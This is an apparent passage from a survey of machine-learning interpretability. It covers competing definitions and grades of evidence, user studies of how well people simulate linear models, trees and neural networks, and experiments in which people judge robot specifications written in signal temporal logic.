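Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, use the same term for agreement between two systems. On their definition, system B is δ-interpretable by system A for an input x if the distance between their outputs is less than δ:

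dist(f_A(x), f_B(x)) < δ

They measure the degree of interpretability by u, the share of inputs for which this is true. For a given pair of systems, a smaller δ makes the standard stricter, so u cannot rise.

Suppose a loan officer approves anyone who meets at least three of the four conditions in the original loan rule. If 1 means approval, 0 means refusal, and δ is 0.5, the officer agrees with the rule on 14 of the 16 kinds of applicant. The exceptions are applicants who have only income and credit history, and those who have only a guarantor and collateral. The rule is therefore interpretable by this officer to a degree of 0.875, even if the officer has never seen it and does not know that the conditions come in pairs.

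Pan and Zhang have a stricter definition for systems whose intermediate results are visible. Each intermediate result in B must be close to a corresponding one in A. This would exclude the officer, who only counts conditions, because the two units of the small loan network check whether a pair is complete. But Pan and Zhang acknowledge that nobody can describe human thinking in enough detail to compare it with a model's calculations. Instead of measuring the distance between results, as the definition requires, they train a network one layer at a time, show a user how each unit responds to sample inputs, and keep the units that the user finds meaningful.

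### Grades of evidence

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed three grades of evaluation in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the system's help. In a human-grounded evaluation, people who need not be experts do a simpler task, such as predicting the model's output or saying how an input would have to change to produce a different output. In a functionally grounded evaluation, researchers measure a proxy for interpretability, such as the depth of a decision tree, without testing people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate for kinds of model that have already done well in tests with people.

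These grades rank the evidence for a model's interpretability, not the model itself. A hospital could run an expensive application-grounded evaluation and find that its doctors didn't understand the model at all, while a decision tree with three tests might be very easy to follow even if nobody had measured anything except its depth. Researchers who reported shorter rules as a gain in comprehensibility relied on functionally grounded evidence without the earlier evaluations that would have justified it.

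### Where the scales disagree

The table shows which of five abilities each level requires. "Yes" means a person must have the ability for the model to qualify for that level. "Assumed" means whoever proposed the level treats the ability as a prerequisite. A dash means the definition does not require the ability.

| Level, aspect or grade | Read the model | Work out an output | Predict the effect of a change | Reason about all cases | Learn something usable |
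|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak learning | – | – | – | – | – |
| Strong learning | Symbols, but no reader | – | – | – | – |
| Ultra-strong learning | Symbols and a learner | – | – | – | Yes |
| Opaque system | – | – | – | – | – |
| Interpretable system | Yes | Implied | – | – | – |
| Comprehensible system | Only the added symbols | – | – | – | – |
| Syntactic aspect: comprehensibility | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
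| Epistemic aspect: justifiability | Assumed | Assumed | – | – | – |
| Pragmatic aspect: plausibility | Assumed | Assumed | – | – | – |
| δ-interpretability as improvement | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| δ-interpretability as agreement | – | Outputs must match | – | – | – |
| Application-grounded evaluation | If the job needs it | If the job needs it | If the job needs it | If the job needs it | If the job needs it |
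| Human-grounded evaluation | If tested | If tested | If tested | If tested | If tested |
| Functionally grounded evaluation | – | – | – | – | – |

None of the definitions specifically requires a person to predict the effect of a change or to reason about all cases. Justifiability comes closest, because a reader may know a constraint that covers every case, such as that no rise in income should ever count against any applicant. But a model can satisfy this constraint without the reader being able to tell. Fürnkranz and colleagues also mention Piltaver and colleagues, who timed people as they used decision trees for several tasks, including classifying cases and validating the tree.

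The scales classify some models differently. A neural network that adds the words "no collateral" to a refusal is comprehensible by Doran, Schulz and Besold's definition, but it meets only Michie's weak criterion. The 41-page tree meets his strong criterion. It might also be quite comprehensible by Fürnkranz and colleagues' definition, because a clerk who follows one path for each applicant may make few mistakes, even without discovering the idea behind the rule.

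### Does each level require the one below?

Michie defined his levels as cumulative, so a system must meet his strong criterion to count as ultra-strong. The strong criterion requires symbolic form, but people may be able to learn from a system without it. For example, a chess player might improve by studying the games of a neural network that produces no explicit rules. This would not be ultra-strong learning under Michie's definition, but the network could still be δ-interpretable in Dhurandhar and colleagues' sense.

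Fürnkranz and colleagues say that the epistemic aspect requires syntactic interpretability, and that the pragmatic aspect requires the epistemic one. The first claim is reasonable if a person has to check a whole model against existing knowledge. But the judge in Breiman's story compared a single branch of a tree with what he knew about District N, and nothing suggests that he could have used the rest. Justifiability, as defined, also does not require that anyone be able to apply the model. An engineer can build a neural network whose score never falls as income rises, and it will satisfy that constraint even if nobody can work out its outputs.

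A model also does not have to fit a reader's knowledge to be useful. The pneumonia model contradicted what doctors knew about asthma, but for someone checking the data, that contradiction was the most valuable part of the model. Fürnkranz and colleagues' ordering works better for persuading a user to accept a model than for finding out what is wrong with it.

Which of these abilities a person needs first depends on the model and the question. The clerk who looked up one weight in the linear model could predict the effect of a change without working out an output. Someone with access to a secret model can learn how it responds to changes by trying them, without reading any of it.

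### Rudin's difference in kind

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, objects to treating readable models and explained black boxes as differing only in degree. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she points out that an inherently interpretable model is its own explanation. A separate explanation of a black box is a second model, and it must differ from the black box somewhere, because otherwise it could replace the black box.

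The officer's policy of requiring three conditions shows how much such a difference can matter. Suppose the lender keeps the original loan rule secret and tells applicants that they need any three of the four conditions. This explanation gives the right decision for 14 of the 16 kinds of applicant, or 87.5%. It is less accurate about the effect of changing one condition. For 8 of the 32 pairs of applicants who differ in exactly one condition, it is wrong about whether the difference affects the decision. Each of the two misclassified kinds of applicant belongs to four of these pairs, and the explanation gets all of them wrong.

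For example, the explanation correctly implies that an applicant with income, a credit history and a guarantor will get a loan. It also implies that she would be refused without the guarantor, although income and credit history are enough. The explanation is wrong about one in eight decisions and about the effects of one in four changes, and the applicant cannot find the mistake by looking at the decision she received.

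But Rudin's distinction is about faithfulness, and a reader can misunderstand a faithful text. Someone who reads the real formula and remembers it as "three out of four" has the same false beliefs as someone who received the explanation. The first reader can at least go back and check the formula, though checking may not help much with the 41-page tree.

Rudin largely accepts that readable models vary in how well people understand them. She describes a spectrum from models in which people can see how all the variables work together to models with only light constraints on their form, and thinks the right constraints depend on the subject area. Those who treat interpretability as a matter of degree can also accept that a clear explanation of a model may be false. Ease of understanding is a matter of degree, unlike the distinction between a model and a description of it.

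### Testing interpretability without people

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers can settle some questions about interpretability without a user study. They describe a user with a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way to judge how far each concept applies to an object, and limited time or computing power. They set out three premises about when a model is interpretable for that user.

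Each concept must have the same meaning in the model as it does for the user. If enlarging an apple raises the user's score for "size", it must also raise the model's score, though not necessarily by the same amount. The model's output must depend only on the concepts it shares with the user. If the model identifies an apple as small and round, changing the background must not change its output. Finally, the model must combine the concepts only in ways the user can reason about.

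Barbiero and colleagues turn each premise into a mathematical condition. Suppose that the user can reason about straight lines but not curves. A continuous function f is a straight line if its value at every point c is the average of its values at equal distances d on either side:

f(c) = ½[f(c + d) + f(c − d)]

If f(c) = c, the average is c and the function passes. If f(c) = c², the average is c² + d², which is too large by d², so the function fails. A computer can run this test. For very small d, it checks whether the function's second derivative is zero.

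Barbiero and colleagues say that a model's interpretability is an objective, formal property once someone has fixed the premises. For example, they made copies of one image in deeper and deeper red, then tested whether three models that handle both images and text could rank them by redness. All three departed significantly from the correct order, and two could give different answers when the same two images swapped places. Because Barbiero and colleagues already knew how red each image was, they could show without recruiting participants that the models did not share the ordinary meaning of "red".

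Barbiero and colleagues find that neither decision trees nor logistic regression has any of the three properties by default, because both methods assume that their inputs are concepts the user shares. That assumption is reasonable for "income" and "guarantor" but not for the x₁₂ in Breiman's equation, and they say it fails by default for images and text. So the trees that Breiman gave an A+ may fail this test, even if they are short, when the user doesn't share the concepts in them.

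The hard part is choosing the premises. A weighted sum passes the straight-line test whether it has two concepts or 2,000. Ruling out the larger sum requires a limit on the number of concepts, and finding a sensible limit requires evidence about people. Barbiero and colleagues faced a similar problem with Steerling-8B, a language model built around labelled concepts. Its predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of its roughly 33,000 human-supervised concepts, so it came close to satisfying their second premise. But they considered even 500 difficult for a person to inspect directly, and when they cut the number to 16, the model's predictions got worse.

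They accept that the choice of premises and the choice of how to display a model's behaviour both depend on users, and they recommend user studies for both. They also say that user studies could test a claim that people can correctly predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. Their view is therefore compatible with a good deal of human testing, as long as it happens before or alongside the formal check. The check itself doesn't need users, just as a builder can confirm that a doorway is 90 centimetres wide without asking anyone in a wheelchair to go through it, as long as the required width was based on measurements of wheelchairs.

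### Different needs for different people

Zhou and Danks (2020) argue in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks* that intelligibility, their general term for this family of properties, is valuable only if it helps people achieve their goals. In their view, it does not belong to a model in isolation, and people with different goals need different kinds of it.

A person identified by a face recognition system can control at most its inputs, and needs to know what would have changed the result, such as her appearance or the lighting. Zhou and Danks call this difference-making intelligibility. Someone who runs photographs through the system needs to know its purpose and the conditions under which it works acceptably, which they call function-based intelligibility. An engineer who wants to improve the system needs causal-process intelligibility, which may involve its parameters, internal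 states and training data. Zhou and Danks assign people to these groups by their goals rather than their jobs, so anyone who wants to understand the system's inner workings counts as an engineer.

Difference-making intelligibility is the ability to predict the effect of a change, which fills a gap in the table. The Austrian phone customer needed this ability after the refusal. It requires no knowledge of how the system works. A person can know that a program's output is x² − y² without knowing whether it squares both numbers and subtracts, or multiplies x + y by x − y. Zhou and Danks conclude that even a deep neural network can be intelligible in this sense if people can use test queries to find out which inputs matter.

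Zhou and Danks use this view to answer a common argument that intelligibility reduces accuracy. According to that argument, intelligible models are a subset of all models, so the best intelligible model cannot be more accurate than the best model overall, and in practice will usually be less accurate. Zhou and Danks reply that this treats accuracy as the only goal. They add that it assumes a single set of intelligible models, when a model that is intelligible to an applicant may not be intelligible to an engineer.

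Other writers start from the audience. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, regard intelligibility as a human-centred concept for which no single solution suits everyone. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, ask why a car is red. In a physics lesson, the answer might be the wavelengths of light it reflects. For police who were looking for a blue car and found it is now red, the answer is that someone painted it.

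Besold and Uckelman conclude that a reason counts as a practical explanation only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question and lets the hearer act in a more informed way. They add that it need not be true, but must at least approximate the truth. Rudin's argument is a reason to doubt that an approximation is enough. "You need three of the four conditions" is a fair approximation of the loan rule, and it might be enough for a journalist describing the lender's general policy. But an applicant with an income and a credit history who believed it would look for a guarantor she did not need.

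Zhou and Danks can accept this criticism, because they judge intelligibility by whether a system gives people the understanding their goals require, whether or not those people think it does. If the applicant wants to know what would change the decision, the facts about the lender's rule determine whether an explanation is good enough for her. A formal check may be the best way to establish those facts. The same explanation might still not help the engineer who has to repair the system.

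## Working out a model's output by hand

Working out an output is easier to test than most of the abilities these levels require. A researcher gives people an input, asks them to predict the model's output and compares their answers with the actual output. People do fairly well at this with small decision trees and short formulas. In one large set of experiments, people who could see how a simple model worked predicted its outputs better but were sometimes worse at noticing when those outputs were wrong.

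### Forward and counterfactual simulation

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) distinguishes forward simulation from counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output for it, then predict how changing the input would affect the output. Researchers now ask both kinds of question about language models too.

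When the output is a category, such as approve or refuse, the score is the percentage of answers that people get right. When it is a number, researchers can take the distance between the model's output m and the person's guess u:

simulation error = |m − u|

Someone who guesses $900,000 when the model predicts $800,000 has an error of $100,000. The average over several inputs is that person's score.

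A good score doesn't mean much by itself, because someone who has seen neither the model nor an explanation may get one too. Suppose a model is right 83% of the time about whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. Anyone who knows what those people earn can match the model 83% of the time by giving the true answers. Hase and Bansal used a model about this accurate, so they chose test cases on which it was right only half the time, so that giving the true answers would score 50%. In the counterfactual test, half of the changes didn't change the output, so answering "no change" every time would also score 50%.

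They also measured how much people learn just from watching a model. In the forward test, participants saw 16 examples of its predictions without explanations and then predicted its output on new cases. Next, they saw the same 16 examples with explanations and answered the same questions. The score for an explanation is the change in accuracy, so a rise from 70% to 80% counts as 10 points. Part of any gain could come from seeing the same examples twice.

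### Pricing an apartment

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to simulate a linear model of apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet, this gives $350,000 + $750,000 − $260,000 = $840,000. The calculation takes two multiplications, one addition and one subtraction. The apartment actually sold for $849,000.

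A second model kept these three numbers and added weights for six more features: bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and a school. It needs eight multiplications and eight additions or subtractions, 12 more operations than the first model. For the same apartment it gives $768,930, only $71,070 less than the first model. The researchers rounded predictions to the nearest $100,000, so both models priced this apartment at $800,000.

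Counterfactual questions about bathrooms are even easier to answer, because another bathroom always adds $350,000 to the model's prediction, even if the apartment has only one bedroom. One real apartment in the data had one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The two-feature model predicted a price of $1,190,000, but the apartment sold for $649,000.

### Does seeing the coefficients help?

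Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited 1,250 people for their first experiment through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They randomly assigned participants to five groups. Four groups had either the two-feature or the eight-feature model, with its coefficients either shown or hidden, and the fifth had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of every apartment. Participants with a model first studied ten apartments along with the model's predictions and the actual prices. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated the real price.

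The first ten of these were ordinary apartments. The last two were the overpriced one with two bathrooms and an invented one with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model priced the invented apartment at $1,516,000, of which $700,000 was for the second and third bathrooms.

On the ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were better at guessing its predictions than people in the other groups. Those who saw all eight coefficients did worst, behind even the people who saw none. They could have ignored six of the features and still got the right rounded answer on all ten apartments, but they had no way of knowing that. So showing people a model's workings can make it harder for them to simulate the model if there is too much to take in.

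The researchers also measured how far people relied on the model, using the distance between its prediction and the person's own estimate of the price. People who saw the two coefficients did not follow their model significantly more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model, although they said they were slightly more confident in it. On average, participants would have estimated ordinary prices better by copying the model than by adjusting its predictions.

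The model overpriced the apartment with three bathrooms, and people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to its price than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that those who could not see them wrongly assumed that the model would take the odd layout into account, so they guessed too low when asked what it would predict. Their own estimates of the apartment's price were still better than those of people who could see the coefficients.

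Three more experiments tested this result.

| Experiment | People recruited | What was different | Effect of visible coefficients on correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Smaller corrections |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match typical American ones | Smaller corrections |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw a model | No significant difference |
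| 4 | 800 | Nobody guessed the model's prediction, and some people got a warning about odd layouts | Smaller corrections without the warning, no significant difference with it |

The third experiment also measured weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the model's. If someone first says $1.0 million, sees the model's prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million, the weight is 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one.

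Visible coefficients may have made people worse at correcting the mistake because people who had just worked out that the model would give a high price were influenced by their own calculation. The numbers on the screen may also have distracted them from the apartment. The first explanation can't account for the whole effect, because in the fourth experiment nobody had to guess the model's prediction, yet people who saw the coefficients still made smaller corrections. Distraction fits the effect of the warning, which told people only that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual but still removed the significant difference. It also fits the third experiment, in which everyone had already considered each apartment without a model in view.

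Seeing a simple model's coefficients therefore helped people compute its output, but it did not help them notice a serious error, and in three of the four experiments it made them worse at correcting one. All four experiments tested members of the public on one kind of model and apartments in one neighbourhood, so doctors or engineers using other models might behave differently. The coefficients were useful to the researchers, who invented the three-bathroom apartment because they could see that $350,000 was too much for an extra bathroom. The researchers were looking for a flaw in the model, while the participants were trying to price apartments.

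### Trees, weighted sums and a small neural network

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) compared a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition test and said they had really tried. Each person worked through all three kinds of model, which had two to five inputs with meaningless names such as *a* and *b*. For the regression and the network, people filled in a worksheet one multiplication at a time.

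After participants had worked out a yes-or-no output, the researchers changed one input slightly and asked for the new output. For the regression and the network, participants could see their earlier calculations but had no blank worksheet to repeat them. Someone guessing would get each question right half the time and both right a quarter of the time.

| Model | Right on the original input | Right after the change | Right on both |
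|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

These results only partly support the usual ranking. People were not significantly better at working out the regression's output than the network's. The difference appeared after the change, when their answers about the network were no longer distinguishable from guesses.

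Slack and colleagues also counted the operations that a computer performs to get each output. A tree needs three operations for every test on the path and two at the end, so a path of five tests takes 17 and a path of ten takes 32. People took longer as the count rose, and some spent more than half an hour on a neural network. They also made more mistakes on trees with higher counts, but accuracy showed no clear trend within the other two kinds of model. People struggled with models that needed more than 100 operations, but all of those were neural networks, so the experiment can't show whether the number of operations or the kind of model caused the difficulty.

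The worksheets may explain some of the gap between the tree and the regression. People had to convert the regression's total into a probability and answer "yes" if the probability was above 0.5. The probability is above 0.5 exactly when the total is above zero, so anyone who knew this could have skipped the conversion, which was the hardest step. After the change, people could follow the tree again from the top, which may be why they did as well as before.

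### What slows people down

A count of operations treats every step as equally hard. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the kind of complexity instead. They wrote sets of rules by hand for recommending food or medicine to imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. A rule might recommend spices or vegetables for a calm alien. Participants worked out a recommendation, checked one they were given, or said whether changing the alien's situation would affect whether a recommendation was right.

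Across six experiments, they recruited 900 people but analysed only 367, mainly because many of the rest failed the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who could already do the tasks. The researchers told them to put accuracy before speed, and the kind of complexity had no significant effect on accuracy. It did affect how long they took:

- Each newly defined concept added about 6 seconds, and in total new concepts could add around 20.
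- Each extra line of rules added about 1 second, and in total greater length could add around 10.
- Repeating the same conditions in several rules added at most a few seconds, which was not statistically significant.

How the rules presented a concept also mattered. Suppose several rules apply to aliens that are either windy-day sleepers or rainy-day sneezers. The rules can spell out that combination each time, or define it once under a name and then use the name. People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the concept was defined separately. Fürnkranz and colleagues had expected such definitions to make rules easier to comprehend. But their nested rules replaced more than half a million flat ones, while the concepts in this experiment appeared only about twice each. A definition may help only if it saves a lot of reading.

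Counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions in all six experiments, and people got more of them wrong. The differences were clearest in the experiments on length and repetition. One would expect this if people had to work out two outcomes and compare them, as with the loan rule.

### Tables, trees and text

People may also find the same rules easier or harder to use depending on how the page sets them out. A decision table has a column for each condition and a row for each combination that matters. As a table, the original loan rule looks like this, with a dash wherever the answer makes no difference:

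| Income | Credit history | Guarantor | Collateral | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | – | – | Approve |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Approve |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Yes | No | No | – | Refuse |
| No | – | Yes | Yes | Approve |
| No | – | Yes | No | Refuse |
| No | – | No | – | Refuse |

The seven rows correspond to the seven leaves of the tree. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues found that participants answered questions about credit decisions more accurately, quickly and confidently with tables than with trees or rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that the disadvantage of larger models was less pronounced in parts of this study.

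In other experiments, people did better with other formats. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes one in which people simulated investment strategies better with trees than with tables. In another, structured text worked better than either when people had to find specific conditions. A table makes it easy to compare cases, while a tree shows the reader which question to ask next, so the best format may depend on the task.

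People don't always prefer the format that helps them most. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports a study in which 231 people predicted the decisions of a computer-controlled agent. They got more answers right with a decision tree than with either of two text descriptions, yet they rated one of the descriptions as significantly more useful than the tree.

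*How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) found that preferences can also differ when nearly everyone understands the model. People read four versions of models for loans and online fraud, including a one-term equation, rules that assign points and a "directional rule". For each version, at least 92% of answers about how a stated condition affected the prediction were correct. This question was easier than most simulation tasks, since someone can know that late payments count against an applicant without knowing whether they are enough for a refusal. People who worked in finance or risk chose the directional rule in 57% of cases and the points in 29%, while researchers in AI and machine learning chose the directional rule in 18% and the points in 72%.

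### Which explanations help, and do people know?

Hase and Bansal tested explanations of neural networks too complicated to work through by hand. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 answers. One network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The students saw one of five kinds of explanation:

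- LIME fits a small linear model around one case and lists a few features with their weights.
- Anchor gives a condition that makes the same prediction very likely whenever it holds.
- The decision boundary method changes the input step by step until the output flips.
- The prototype method shows the most similar example that the model has stored.
- The composite combines all four.

Before any explanations, students were right 71% of the time about the income model and 63% about the review model. LIME raised accuracy on the income model by about 11 percentage points, plus or minus 9. Prototypes raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by about 10 points, with a similar margin of error. None of the other gains was large enough to rule out chance, and the composite did not clearly help. The researchers made 20 such comparisons, so about one would be expected to pass the usual statistical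 threshold even if no explanation worked. The two gains are therefore encouraging but far from certain.

One failure shows why counterfactual questions are hard to answer from an explanation. A review called a film "bittersweet", and the model classified it as positive. The researchers changed several words, including "bittersweet" to "teary", and the output became negative. Anchor's explanation had listed "bittersweet" as its only condition. From this, the students could tell when to expect a positive output, but not what would happen without the word. After seeing the various explanations, they answered this question correctly only 7 times out of 13.

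The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model had made its prediction. LIME and the composite got the highest ratings, although the composite had not clearly improved accuracy. For film reviews, the researchers estimated that a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, so ratings might predict accuracy slightly or not at all. In the alien experiments, by contrast, people's ratings of difficulty largely followed how long they took. People may know that a task was hard without knowing whether they got it right, though Lage and colleagues note that faster workers on Mechanical Turk also earn more per hour.

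### Is simulation a good test of understanding?

A clerk with enough time could work out the output of any neural network of the kind described earlier, since every step is simple arithmetic. A network with a billion weights that uses each one once needs about two billion operations for a single prediction. At ten seconds per operation, the clerk would need more than 600 years without a break. If simulation had no time limit, every such network would count as interpretable.

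A time limit excludes the giant network, but the clerk won't necessarily understand the models that remain. The clerk can use the 41-page tree, for example, without discovering the idea behind it. Something similar may have happened to the people who worked through the small neural networks. They did better than chance on the original input, so many of them could follow the arithmetic, but no better than chance when the input changed. With a fresh worksheet they would probably have done better, but by repeating the arithmetic rather than using anything they had learned about the model.

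People can also predict a model's outputs without having read it. In Hase and Bansal's forward tests, students got about 70% of the answers right after seeing only 16 examples, when guessing would have given 50%. A loan officer who has worked beside a secret model for years might do much better. Molnar defines interpretability by how consistently a person can predict a model's result, so by his definition the secret model would be highly interpretable to this officer. That is reasonable if the officer only needs to know what to expect. But predicting the outputs doesn't show that the model is readable, so researchers testing a model's form or an explanation need to measure how well people predict without it as a baseline.

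Unusual inputs can help distinguish knowing how a model works from being familiar with its outputs. Someone who had only seen the apartment model's prices for ordinary homes had little reason to expect $1.5 million for one bedroom and three bathrooms, while someone with the two coefficients could calculate it. But a correct calculation shows only that the person knows what the model will do, and the people with the coefficients corrected that price the least.

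## Judging everything a readable specification allows

The apartment model gives one price for each apartment, so a person can check it one calculation at a time. Many robots instead follow a specification, which states what the robot must do and avoid, and lets it choose any behaviour that satisfies those rules. Validating a specification therefore means judging every behaviour it permits. People have been poor at this in experiments, even when the specification was no longer than a paragraph.

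### "Always" and "eventually"

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for making statements about time. Signal temporal logic, or STL, describes quantities that change, such as a robot's position or speed. Its simplest statements compare a quantity with a number, as in "speed is below 2". A formula can join these with "and", "or" and "not", and it can say when they must hold:

- **G**₍ₐ,ᵦ₎ φ, read as "always", means that φ holds at every moment from a to b.
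- **F**₍ₐ,ᵦ₎ φ, read as "eventually", means that φ holds at one or more moments from a to b.

Suppose a robot plays capture the flag in a corridor of five squares:

```
square:    0       1       2       3       4
          home            flag            red
```

The robot starts at home, and at each step it moves one square or stays where it is. It has four steps. It wins if it reaches the flag and brings it home, and it loses if it runs out of time or comes within one square of the red player, who never moves. An engineer gives it this specification:

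always, from step 0 to 4: at least 2 squares from red

AND eventually, from step 0 to 4: at the flag

The first line keeps the robot on squares 0, 1 and 2. There are 29 four-step paths that stay on those squares. In 16 of them the robot never gets past square 1, so it misses the flag. The specification permits the other 13, but only the path 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 wins. In the other 12 the robot takes the flag but doesn't bring it home in time. For example, it may stand on the flag's square until the game ends.

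Adding the line "eventually, from step 0 to 4: at home" wouldn't fix this, because the robot is at home at step 0 and all 13 paths already satisfy it. A reader can easily assume that "reach the flag" and "be at home" must happen in that order, but the formula doesn't require it. Requiring the robot to be at home at step 4 instead leaves only the winning path.

### Claims of interpretability

Researchers who train robots to follow such formulas often call the results interpretable, because every symbol has a precise meaning and anyone who knows the notation can translate the formula into English. To look for evidence behind these claims, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, searched a database for papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic and interpretability, and found 25 that claimed people could interpret their specifications. Three cited social science research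 in support, but none of these used it to design its method. None of the 25 had anyone except its own authors interpret a specification.

The problem extends well beyond temporal logic. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, collected 18,254 papers with keywords about explainability or interpretability. Only 253 also used terms that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the collection, included a study with human participants. A keyword search can miss studies that use unusual terms, and not every paper in the collection needed such a study. But even if the search had missed nine studies for every one it found, the proportion would be only about 7%.

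### Sixty-two people check a robot's rules

Siu and colleagues then ran the missing test. They recruited 62 adults, mostly volunteers from the general public, and emailed research groups to find people who knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Participants learned the rules of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, the STL notation and how to read a decision tree. They then answered practice questions and received feedback.

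Each person judged 30 specifications, drawn at random from 60. For each one they saw the starting positions and chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it. In the corridor, this would be true of a rule to reach the flag in one step.
- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and loses.

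Each specification was a raw formula, a decision tree, or English text with one statement per line and indentation to show which statements belonged together. Participants earned $5, plus about 67 cents for each correct answer, and the best performer won another $25.

On average, people got 13.6 of the 30 right (45%), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They said they preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their scores. This suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main obstacle, because the text had none. Longer or more deeply nested specifications were not significantly harder, but all of them were fairly short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

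People tended to be right about valid specifications and wrong about those that allowed the robot to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the corridor, someone who did this would find the path 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 and approve a specification that permits 12 ways to lose. People may also have been inclined to approve whatever they saw, and the results don't show which explanation is right.

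People more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28, where 1 would be a perfect relation). The 13 people who knew the field well were very confident, and not significantly more so when they were right. The other 49 were slightly more confident when right, by about an eighth of a standard deviation. With only 13 experts, the experiment could have missed a difference that small. Even so, an expert's confidence would have been little help to a colleague deciding which approvals to double-check.

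### What a score of 45% means

Picking among the three answers at random would get 33% right on average, so the participants had learned something. But half of the 60 specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time, without reading anything, would average 15 right out of 30 and beat the average participant. This strategy would also approve every robot that could lose, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean safer judgments.

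The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, who had no way of knowing that half the specifications were valid. The scoring also gave no credit to people who correctly rejected a specification but chose the wrong reason, so they may have made the right decision to accept or reject more than 45% of the time.

People's scores also varied widely. If everyone had had the same 45% chance of getting each question right, the standard deviation over 30 questions would have been about 9 percentage points, but it was 20. Some people were therefore much better at this than others, and their knowledge of formal methods explains only a small part of the difference.

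### Making people draw the robot's path

Changing the format, the training or the procedure could improve on this. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tried changing the procedure. It borrowed active learning from education research, where students tend to learn more by doing something with the material than by only reading or hearing it.

Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications for a robot on a grid. A control group only read them. A second group had to justify each answer by first drawing paths for the robot. "Valid" required three winning paths that satisfied the specification, and "invalid" required one losing path that satisfied it. A third group did the same, but software rejected any path that broke the specification.

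The control group got 62% right, the group that drew paths 66%, and the group that also got software feedback 67%. The overall average was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people took, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. The differences in scores were not significant, but the groups were small. A rough calculation from the reported figures puts the effect of drawing with feedback between 6 points worse and 16 points better than only reading, so the method could still be useful.

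Without feedback, 34% of the paths people drew broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy. But drawing correct paths didn't guarantee a correct answer. When a specification was invalid, people who answered incorrectly were more likely than those who answered correctly to have drawn paths that satisfied it. Someone can draw three permitted, winning paths and still overlook a fourth permitted path that loses. Some of those who correctly answered "invalid" must also have supported their answer with a losing path that the specification ruled out, which doesn't show that the specification is invalid.

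It would be a mistake to read the rise from 45% to 65% as progress, because the two experiments differed in too many ways.

| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Score expected from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Questions per person | 30 | 10 |
| What the robot must do to win | Avoid red, reach the flag, return home | Avoid red, reach the goal within 30 steps |
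| Symbols in each specification | 17–49 | 43–97 |
| People who gave up | No exclusions reported | 8 excluded |
| Average score | 45% | 65% |

The scores are 12 and 15 points above random guessing, a gap of 3 points rather than 20. Hurley and colleagues' robot also never had to return home, so nobody could make the mistake in the corridor example. But their specifications were longer.

The experiment did not show the bias towards approval. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. Having only one way to answer "invalid" may have made that answer easier to choose. The experiment also collected far fewer answers than the 1,860 collected in 2023, so it was less likely to detect a bias of the same size.

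### Misreading what a formula leaves out

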